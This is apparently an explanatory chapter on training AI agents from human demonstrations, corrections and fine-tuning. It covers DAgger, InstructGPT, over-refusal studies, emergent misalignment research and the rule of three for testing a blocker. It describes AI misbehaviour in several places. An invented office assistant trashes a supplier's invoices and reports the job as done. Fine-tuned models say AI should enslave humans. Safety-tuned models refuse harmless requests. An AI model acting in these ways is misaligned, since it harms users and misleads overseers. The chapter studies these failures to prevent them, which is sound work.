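The last test used four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches (separate versions of a project's code), and varied how precisely the user described what to delete. Anthropic had found the classifier weakest on vague requests. Claude Opus may also have applied a stricter standard than Anthropic's rules, and some actions may never have reached the classifier, because auto mode allows file changes within a project without checking them. The difference between 7% and 81% therefore partly reflects the tests' different definitions of a dangerous action.

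A firm could use clicks on permission requests as free human labels, with an approval meaning "acceptable" and a refusal meaning "harmful". But if the office assistant's users were as inattentive as the testers in the experiment, their clicks would label 86% of clearly dangerous actions as acceptable, and a blocker trained on those labels would learn the same mistake. Refusals would be more useful than approvals, since a user who clicks through out of habit doesn't refuse anything.

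## Teaching an agent the right action in each situation

A demonstration labels a situation with the right action, whereas a user who refuses a permission request stops one action without showing the agent what to do instead. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. A competent person does the task while a program records each situation and the person's action. Developers then train the agent to imitate the person, with the situation as the input and the person's action as the label. The result is a policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. An answer that somebody writes for a chatbot to copy is also a demonstration, usually of a single step.

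The training is much the same as for a spam filter. If the policy gives the person's action a probability of p, the loss for that step is −log p. The label contains no information about how bad each mistake would be, and the loss is the same whichever wrong actions get the remaining probability. Suppose the person archived a newsletter, and two policies both give archiving a probability of 0.9. The first gives the remaining 0.1 to asking the user, and the second gives it to deleting the message permanently. Both have a loss of 0.11, even though the second would delete the message one time in ten.

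### How one mistake leads to others

Developers can test a cloned policy on demonstrations kept out of training. The test measures how often the policy differs from the person in situations that the person reached. But when the agent is in use, its own actions determine which situations it faces next. If it has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In the other 63% of runs, the first mistake may take the agent into a situation that nobody has labelled, where its error rate could be far above 1%.

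Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let T be the number of steps and ε the error rate in the person's situations, and count each wrong step as a cost of 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. If it comes at the first step, all T steps may go wrong. If it comes at the second, T − 1 steps may go wrong, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

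ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that this mistake can spoil. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the limit on the extra cost more simply as T²ε, and adds that the cost does grow this way in some tasks.

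The table shows the expected number of wrong steps at an error rate of 0.1%.

| Steps in the run | Each mistake affects one step | First mistake spoils the rest of the run | Limit T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Most real tasks fall between the second and third columns, depending on how well the agent recovers from mistakes. Skilled people rarely demonstrate how to recover, because they rarely make mistakes.

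Ross and colleagues saw the effect in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A simple program learned from a human expert's laps to choose the steering based on a shrunken image of the game. Giving the program more laps did not reduce its falls. The laps were all very similar and didn't show how to get back from the edge.

They found the same problem in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so none of its examples showed a jump from right next to one.

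### Labelling the situations the agent reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The person does the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The agent runs with this policy, and a program records the situations it reaches.
3. The person labels each of these situations with the action they would take there.
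4. The developer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

The agent's actions determine which situations the person labels, but they never become labels. If the kart drifts towards the edge, the person labels the view from there with the steering that would bring the kart back.

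In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The program almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. The cloned program used the same simple steering method but did not improve with extra laps, so the gain came from labelling different situations. A program trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random between policies from different rounds, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

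The expert can also control some steps in early rounds, which stops a weak agent from spending whole runs stuck in one place. In Super Mario Bros., the researchers let the expert control every step in the first round, half in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The resulting agent covered an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. An agent trained with expert control in only the first round covered 2,980, so expert control in later rounds made little difference here.

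DAgger also helped less in a task where mistakes had little effect on later inputs. A program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at each letter as a clue to the next. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess changed the clue to the next letter but not the image of it.

### What DAgger guarantees

Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can limit the extra cost, compared with the expert's, to

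uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve on the situations from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With 100 steps, an ε of 0.1% and a u of 3, the first term is 0.3. The corresponding limit for plain cloning, T²ε, is 10.

The improvement depends on u staying small as runs get longer, so mistakes must be recoverable. An expert who takes over a drifting kart can steer it back to the middle of the track within a few steps. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the limit is again proportional to the square of T. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for the actions that matter most to safety, such as sending a password to a stranger, which the agent can't undo.

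The agent must also be able to act well in all the situations it has reached, including strange ones. If no available policy can match the expert there, ε stays high however many labels the expert provides. The guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to u times T, and the expert's share of control to shrink towards zero. It covers only the best policy in the series, which may not be the last.

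The training method must have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss comes close to that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Retraining on all the data achieves this if the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The losses of large neural networks don't have this shape, so the proof doesn't directly cover agents built on language models. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that developers of complex policies often use gradient descent on each new batch instead of retraining on everything.

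In DAgger, the agent also makes its mistakes before anyone labels them, so an agent that can do lasting damage should run in a test environment or behind a blocker.

### When demonstrations are enough

Bringing an expert back for every round is expensive, and plain cloning doesn't always do worse on longer runs. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and a developer is choosing among a million possible policies, one of which does exactly what the expert does. The developer records 2,000 of the expert's complete runs and picks any policy that matches all of them.

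If a policy would depart from the person's actions at some point in more than 1% of runs, its chance of matching all 2,000 recorded runs is less than 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Even if nearly all of the million policies were this bad, the chance that any of them would match every recorded run is below 0.2%. So the agent will almost certainly depart from the person's actions in at most 1% of runs, whether a run has 10 steps or 1,000. Until it departs, it meets only situations that the person could have met.

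If a run either succeeds or fails, this agent fails at most one percentage point more often than the person. If every step can add a penalty of 1, the extra penalty is at most 0.01 × T, where T is the number of steps, so this limit grows with T rather than T². This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's limit, which takes the error rate per step as given, because longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps and can lower that rate.

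The argument holds only if the policy can copy the person exactly and applies the same rule at every step. If each step had its own rule, the number of possible policies would grow with the length of the run. The racing program may not have met the first condition, because a weighted sum of pixel values probably can't reproduce human steering. In Super Mario Bros., the expert could read the game's internal state, but the cloned player received only features of the image, so no number of demonstrations could have taught it to act on the information it lacked.

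The same problem can affect an office assistant. Suppose an employee archives a supplier's message because a colleague said the matter was settled. The assistant's record doesn't contain that conversation, so the demonstration teaches it to archive messages that may still need an answer.

### Corrections for language-model agents

Recent studies have applied these ideas to coding agents, with a stronger language model in place of the human expert. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, began by measuring how far agents drift from the expert they were trained to copy. They ran the agents and the expert on the same 10 programming problems. At every turn, they turned the record of each run so far into a list of numbers and compared the agents' lists with the expert's. The distance between them dipped until about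 turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and rose more slowly after that.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small language models, the students, to fix bugs in real software, using a larger model as the teacher. At each turn, the program randomly chose to carry out either the student's action or the teacher's, and it chose the teacher's less often as training went on. The teacher's action became the label for that situation even when the program carried out the student's.

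The researchers compared this with four other ways of training the same students. The first trained the student to copy the teacher's successful runs. The second used reinforcement learning without a teacher, on a smaller set of problems. In the third, the student began each run and the teacher finished it. In the fourth, the student always acted alone, and the teacher's probabilities for each piece of the student's text served as the training signal. The table gives the share of 466 test problems that each student solved.

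| Training | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher's probabilities guide the training | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student begins, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random choice at each turn (DAgger) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

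DAgger solved about 20 more problems than cloning with the smaller student and 30 more with the larger one. The smaller gain could be partly luck, but DAgger came first with both students. Li and colleagues also checked how closely the smaller student's choices matched the teacher's during the student's own runs. With cloning, the difference shrank and then grew again as training continued, while with DAgger it shrank and stayed low. This fits the explanation that the teacher's runs don't cover the situations the student creates.

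Lauffer and colleagues had the student begin each run and the expert take over at a random turn, up to the thirtieth. In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed its tests, and trained the student only on the expert's steps. The student, a model with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2% of 500 test problems before this training. It solved 39.0% after training on 1,922 runs, half of them begun by the student and half done by the expert alone. Training it instead on 3,000 runs done by the expert alone raised the figure only to 36.0%.

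When the researchers also trained this student on its own steps from the same successful runs, the result fell to 31.8%, which erased nearly all the gain. With a smaller student, including these steps made no difference. A successful run can contain many useless or mistaken steps, and training on them teaches the agent to repeat them. The researchers also had to remove runs that had passed the tests but in which the agent had repeated one action or read files over and over.

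Both studies measured how many bugs the agents fixed, not how much harm they did. A teacher model can label every turn of thousands of runs, but paying people to do this would be expensive. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could provide the corrections instead, but did not test this.

### One round with the office assistant

Suppose the firm's staff have recorded 200 mailbox tasks, averaging 8 steps each, and the firm has trained the office assistant on these 1,600 examples. On other tasks done by staff, the assistant chooses the same action they did 97% of the time. The firm then lets it do 50 tasks in copies of real mailboxes, where it can't send real emails or permanently delete anything. An employee labels the 400 situations it reaches. Four of these situations come from one run.

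| Situation | What the assistant did | The employee's label |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes, "Clear out the old newsletters" | Searched for newsletters and found 300 messages | Make the same search |
| Some of the 300 messages come from a supplier | Moved all 300 to the trash | Open the supplier's messages to see what they are |
| All 300 messages are in the trash, and nobody has checked the supplier's | Told the user that the job was done | Check the supplier's messages and restore any invoices |
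| The user asks for the supplier's latest invoice, which isn't in the inbox | Asked the supplier to send it again | Search the trash |

The last two situations could not have come from the staff's demonstrations, because staff never put the invoices in the trash. The labels for those situations teach the assistant to repair its own mistake, while the label in the second row teaches it to avoid the mistake. Each example includes the assistant's earlier actions as part of the situation, but the firm doesn't train the assistant to repeat them.

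Suppose the employee would have acted differently in 60 of the 400 situations, or 15%. The assistant's error rate in its own runs is then five times the 3% measured on the staff's tasks. At 30 seconds per situation, the employee needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to label all 400, which both reveals this error rate and produces the new training examples. The firm adds all 400 examples to the original 1,600, including the 340 where the employee agreed with the assistant. If it added only the 60 corrections, the assistant might start to change actions that had been right.

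The firm also has to treat "stop and ask the user" as an action people can demonstrate. Employees may rarely choose it, because they know things the assistant doesn't. The firm should therefore instruct them to choose the best action for someone who has only the assistant's record. The label should include the question, such as "Do you want to keep the supplier's newsletters?"

Employees have to be consistent about when the assistant should ask. If they label 30 of 100 similar situations "ask" and the other 70 "archive", an assistant that always takes the most probable action will never ask in situations like these. If the firm wants the assistant to ask, the firm has to say so in the rule and correct the 70 "archive" labels.

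After retraining, the assistant may check the supplier's messages and ask the user about them, which leads to new situations. One user might reply "whatever you think", and another might not reply for three days. If the staff always knew what to do without asking, their demonstrations include neither situation, so the firm labels both in the next round. The firm can stop when employees disagree with the assistant about as rarely in its own runs as in the staff's tasks. It should then test the versions on new tasks to choose among them, since the latest isn't always the best.

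### What a human override means

Once the assistant is in use, the firm gets more labels whenever a user stops one of its actions and does something else. What the user does instead is the label for training the policy, whatever the reason for the override. If the user then finishes the job, the remaining steps also show how to recover, much like the expert's steps in the experiment by Lauffer and colleagues.

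Training a blocker requires knowing why the user stepped in. Suppose users override 40 actions in a month. Six of the actions would have done harm, and in the other 34 cases the user preferred another way, such as archiving newsletters instead of moving them to the trash. If the firm labels all 40 actions "harmful", 85% of the labels are wrong, and the blocker will learn to stop acceptable actions. If the firm treats them all as preferences, the blocker gets no examples from the 6 harmful cases. The firm could have the assistant ask the user to click either "This would have done harm" or "I'd do it differently". Preferences also vary between users, so the firm should store them as notes about each user instead of training every user's assistant on them.

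An override can also come long after the mistake that led to it. A user might step in when the assistant writes to the supplier for another copy of the invoice, although the mistake was putting the invoice in the trash two steps earlier. If the firm labels only the step that the user stopped, the assistant learns not to write to suppliers. Somebody has to read back through the record and label the earlier step too.

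## Fine-tuning language models on chosen answers

The invented firm corrected its office assistant by training it on actions an employee had chosen. Developers of language models do the same with whole answers, in a process called supervised fine-tuning. People write or select a good answer to each prompt (the text that a user sends), and developers train an existing model to make those answers more probable. This training can change far more of the model's behavior than the kind of answer in the training set, so the people choosing the answers have to consider what else the model might learn from them.

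### Learning an answer word by word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to clear out the old newsletters, and an employee writes "Should I keep the supplier's messages?" as the right answer. If each word is one token, the model's probabilities before fine-tuning might be as follows.

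| Next word in the employee's answer | Probability | Loss (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| Should | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| keep | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| supplier's | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| messages | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The model computes each word's probability given the employee's earlier words. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, about 0.0025, and the losses add up to 5.98. Half of the loss comes from the first word, which in effect determines whether the model asks or acts.

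Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the loss. If the model gives a word probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's score is p − 1 for the employee's word and p for any other word. The slope for "Should" is −0.95, so its score goes up. If the model had given "Deleted", as in "Deleted all 300 messages", a probability of 0.60, its slope would be 0.60. Its score would then go down more than that of any less likely word, regardless of whether deletion is dangerous.

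Developers usually calculate the loss only on the answer, so that the model doesn't learn to write the user's messages. If they add up the loss over all the words, a 200-word answer contributes about 33 times as many terms as a six-word question. When the model is in use, it continues from its own words instead of an employee's, so a bad start can lead to a bad continuation, as with an agent's actions.

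### The people who wrote InstructGPT's answers

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to continue text from the internet rather than to do what users ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model of the kind now used in chatbots.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and tested whether they recognised sensitive text, ranked answers much as the researchers did and responded well to delicate prompts. Of the 19 who later answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

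The training set contained 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Customers sent 1,430 of the prompts, and contractors wrote the other 11,295 because few people sent plain instructions to GPT-3 at the time. There were fewer separate tasks than prompts, because a contractor sometimes wrote one instruction with several sample questions and answers, which a program turned into several training examples. Half of the answers to contractors' own prompts were no longer than 18 tokens.

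OpenAI told the contractors to work out what the user wanted, to skip very unclear prompts, and to consider whether an answer was true and whether it could do harm. When these aims conflicted, the contractors had to put helpfulness first in the training answers, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. Ouyang and colleagues explained that teaching the model to refuse would have required difficult decisions, because different applications carry different risks, and warned that a model trained to refuse might also refuse harmless requests.

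After training the model on demonstrations, OpenAI trained it further by reinforcement learning, using people's rankings of its answers, so the finished InstructGPT's results reflect both kinds of training. But contractors also preferred the version trained only on demonstrations to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt.

The developers trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times over. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving. One likely reason is that a prompt has many good answers, while the loss penalizes every wording except the contractor's.

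### A few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many safety examples a model needs. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions with answers. The model trained on these alone gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand.

They then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The requests came from people who had tried to provoke another model into harmful answers. GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote new answers, most of them refusals, which the researchers reviewed. The fine-tuned model's answers became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and much less harmful with 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training set. Harmfulness was scored automatically, but the researchers' own comparisons of answers showed the same trend. The model's general ability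 hardly changed. On a standard set of yes/no questions, it scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

But the model with 2,000 safety examples refused or responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "How can I kill weeds?" and "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues call this exaggerated safety, and others call it over-refusal. The prompts were meant to provoke this behavior, so the model would refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests.

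The researchers suspect that the training set had too few harmless requests with alarming words. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "kill" occurs in 300 of the 2,000 refused requests and in 10 of the 20,000 ordinary ones. Refusal is then the right answer to 97% of the training prompts with that word, so the model could learn to refuse whenever the word appears. Cutting the refused requests to 500 in the same proportions lowers the share only to 88%. Keeping all 2,000 and adding 300 harmless requests with "kill", each with a helpful answer, lowers it to 49%. Removing refusals would therefore do less to correct this shortcut than adding harmless counterparts, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does for classifiers. Bianchi and colleagues did not test adding them.

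The wording of the requests also mattered. A model trained on questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", later obeyed harmful instructions more often than one trained on instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Training on an equal mix of the two worked about as well as training on instructions alone. Without this training, the model rejected hateful claims when asked for its opinion but wrote arguments for them when instructed to. A developer who only asks for a model's opinion could miss that it will write such arguments.

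Much newer models still over-refuse, including GPT-5.5 in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Adding reasons to the answers may not solve this, since the classifiers in *Paved with True Intents* wrote out the user's intent and still flagged harmless requests.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Safety examples that teach a model to refuse requests about killing people can also make it refuse requests about killing weeds. Harmful examples can affect a model's answers to a much wider range of requests. In a Nature article that followed a February 2025 preprint, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw, without comment or warning.

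The fine-tuned model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, suggested that a user tired of her husband hire a killer, and told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (roughly, harmful or hostile to people), while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this spread of harmful behavior from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

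They trained several other versions for comparison.

| Training examples | Conduct on other questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in response to ordinary requests | 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code in response to ordinary requests | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance to teach a class | No similar misalignment |
| Compliance with openly harmful requests | Complies with such requests, but shows no similar misalignment |

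The secure-code version shows that training on code wasn't the cause. The teaching version is more revealing because it changed only the requests and kept the answers from the original experiment. A helpful assistant would give flawed code to a teacher who wants to show students a flaw, but it wouldn't slip the same code into a customer's program. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model's behavior depends on the intent the examples imply as well as on what the answers contain.

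The same answer can teach a model different things depending on the input people pair it with. The insecure code is consistent with at least two lessons, "write flawed code" and the broader "harm the user". Learning either would lower the loss, and the labels don't rule out the broader lesson.

The main test had only eight questions, which the researchers had selected, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The 20% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often such a model would do harm in ordinary use, and the researchers acknowledge that these tests may not predict practical harm.

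### How common the effect is

Training a model on bad advice can have the same effect as training it on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, using bad advice on health, law, education, careers, money, cars, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, though this may partly be because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the judge counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

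Even harmless answers can have this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, whereas one trained to express popular tastes did not. A person checking each of the unusual answers for harm would have accepted them all.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models when they repeated the training from different random starting points. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so the researchers recommend stopping training earlier. In a second set of experiments with medical data, early stopping avoided a related problem, a general loss of truthfulness,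 in 67% of cases.

Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early would be enough. In an open coding model, they could tell the insecure-code version from the secure-code version after about 40 training steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving. Part of the disagreement between the two studies may be over when a model has learned a task well enough. A developer who accepts slightly worse performance has more room to stop before misalignment appears.

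Most of these experiments use answers written by a language model, often one instructed to be wrong or malicious. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained models were also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The danger from honest labellers' mistakes is therefore less certain than the danger from thousands of deliberately bad answers.

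The measured rate of misalignment also changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or pass mark, according to evidence cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's test covers eight kinds of misconduct, compares each model with its state before fine-tuning, and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one.

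### Why a narrow lesson might spread

One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many characters from their original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters, or personas, in GPT-4o's internal states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that represents each state as a combination of a few features from a list of 2.1 million. They identified the features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then tested the 1,000 that had increased most by adding each one to the model's states.

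Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. Adding the most effective one, which the researchers call a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Models that write out their reasoning showed similar signs. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, some referred to themselves as a "bad boy" or another character.

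Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for possible sources of these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the explanation more strictly. The researchers identified a small set of internal directions that were shared across four unrelated training subjects and existed before any fine-tuning. When they removed these directions from the model's internal states throughout training, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to an untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

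Such interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they don't show that the model switches to a single, general malicious persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that malicious behavior spreads more to questions that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal states for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. The closer a test prompt's internal state was to the training average, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. A model merely told to act maliciously showed no such pattern.

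This correlation probably overstates the relationship for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts and reported the layer of the model where the correlation was strongest. Their automatic judge's scores also agreed only moderately with a person's (correlation 0.60). Still, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

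Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data but kept its content, rewriting medical advice and unusual tastes as code, and insecure code as advice. Misalignment was lower in the code format for every model and dataset, by 52.5% on average. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment after different kinds of training. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, the directions for medical and financial advice scored 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

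The findings are partly compatible. Features that exist before fine-tuning can spread misalignment from one subject to another, while the similarity of the prompts affects where it appears. The findings conflict on whether all harmful training sets rely on the same features. The four subjects with shared directions might have had similar formats, as medical and financial advice did, but that would need a direct test.

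Another proposal, in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues found misalignment in a model that had received no such training, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Loss of good conduct may still contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weaken during harmful fine-tuning, and that strengthening them again can restore good conduct. For many of these features, though, weakening them in the original model did little to make it misaligned.

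*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the model loses its ability to handle different characters. Models trained on insecure code gave ratings close to the top of the scale, unlike ordinary models playing toxic characters. This is evidence against the idea that the model simply starts playing a villain, although a damaged model could also have stronger malicious features. None of these explanations yet lets a developer reliably predict from a new set of labels whether a model will apply what it learns from them more broadly.

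### Accounting for a bad answer in the prompt

The teaching version of the insecure-code experiment suggests a way to limit the spread without changing any answers. Tan and colleagues add a line describing the unwanted trait to each training prompt, then leave it out when the model is in use. They call this inoculation prompting.

In a simple test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts had no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. It learned the capitals less well than it had without the instruction, so the method didn't separate the two habits perfectly.

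The loss helps explain this. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the line and 0.95 with it. The slope of the loss with respect to that word's score shrinks from −0.99 to −0.05, so training on that word changes the model much less. The capitals are still improbable with the line, so training still pushes the model toward them.

Tan and colleagues then used the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three training sets that cause emergent misalignment, including the one with unusual tastes, and it greatly reduced misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow habit and wrote insecure code even without the line. A more specific line that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar line that didn't mention errors had no such effect, so the meaning of the line matters.

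*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the idea on training that encouraged playful, brief answers. When a line in the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned nearly as much playfulness as it did without the line, but almost none of the brevity. Lines that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to limit its spread more. In one case, training with the line reduced the trait.

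Tan and colleagues found that certain standing instructions, including "You write insecure code", could still make inoculated models give broadly misaligned answers. The models from the teaching version behaved similarly. Both kinds of model may therefore still be misaligned even when they answer ordinary questions well.

### Repair with good answers

A developer who discovers misalignment after training can fine-tune the model again on good answers. Wang and colleagues report that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Good examples on an unrelated subject also helped. Emergent misalignment may appear only when most of the training examples are harmful. Betley and colleagues cite a finding from the same OpenAI study that at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code before it appeared. A few careless labels are therefore unlikely to cause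 it, at least with code, but they can still teach the model to repeat those mistakes.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how easily such repairs succeed. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. A repair that depends on answer length might fail when users ask for longer or shorter answers, although these experiments don't refute the OpenAI result.

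### Choosing answers for the office assistant

For the office assistant, these results lead to several practical rules.

- **Use prompts like those that users will send.** Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections. Both versions did slightly worse than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections had many questions with short, checkable answers, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas. The firm should therefore prefer a few thousand real mailbox requests, with private details removed, to a huge collection of general ones.

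- **Keep the facts that justify an answer.** Suppose a user confirms that the assistant may permanently delete 300 messages, but the firm's program cuts the confirmation from the training example. The answer is the same, yet it now shows an assistant that destroys mail without permission. The teaching version of the insecure-code experiment suggests that such missing context can affect conduct well beyond deletion.

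- **Add refusals gradually, along with harmless counterparts.** Bianchi and colleagues' results make 500 refusals per 20,000 examples a sensible starting point, not a fixed quota. For a refused request to send a password to an outsider, the firm can add a request to send the public link for resetting one, with a helpful answer. It should phrase some requests as questions and others as instructions, since training on questions alone carried over poorly.

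- **Have specialists check plausible answers.** Subtly wrong advice caused at least as much misalignment as obvious errors in Wang and colleagues' experiments. An employee who only looks for offensive or absurd text would miss an answer that calmly gives the wrong rule for keeping invoices.

- **Compare several saved versions of the model.** More training improved InstructGPT's answers in people's judgement, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that it could bring on misalignment. The firm can save the assistant at several points and choose one that does its job well and still behaves well on questions unrelated to mail. It should put the same questions to the model from before fine-tuning, and to one trained on harmless answers in the same format, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does.

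- **Match the length of repair examples to the answers they replace.** If the assistant has learned from long, harmful emails, 200 one-line refusals may teach it mainly to be brief. The firm should include good emails of similar length, then test the repaired assistant on both short and long tasks.

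## Testing a labelled system before relying on it

Suppose the invented firm has trained its office assistant and a blocker, and is deciding whether to let the assistant work in real mailboxes. The firm tests the blocker on harmful actions that it kept out of training, and the blocker stops every one. How far it can trust this result depends on how many actions the firm tested, where they came from and who labelled them.

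### The rule of three

If a blocker misses a share p of harmful actions, its chance of stopping n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. A blocker that misses 1% would stop 100 in a row about 37% of the time, so a clean result on 100 cases doesn't rule it out. By the usual 95% standard, the firm can rule out a miss rate if a blocker that bad would pass no more than 5% of the time. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

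Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. They recommend it for more than 30 cases.

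| Harmful cases, all stopped | Miss rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

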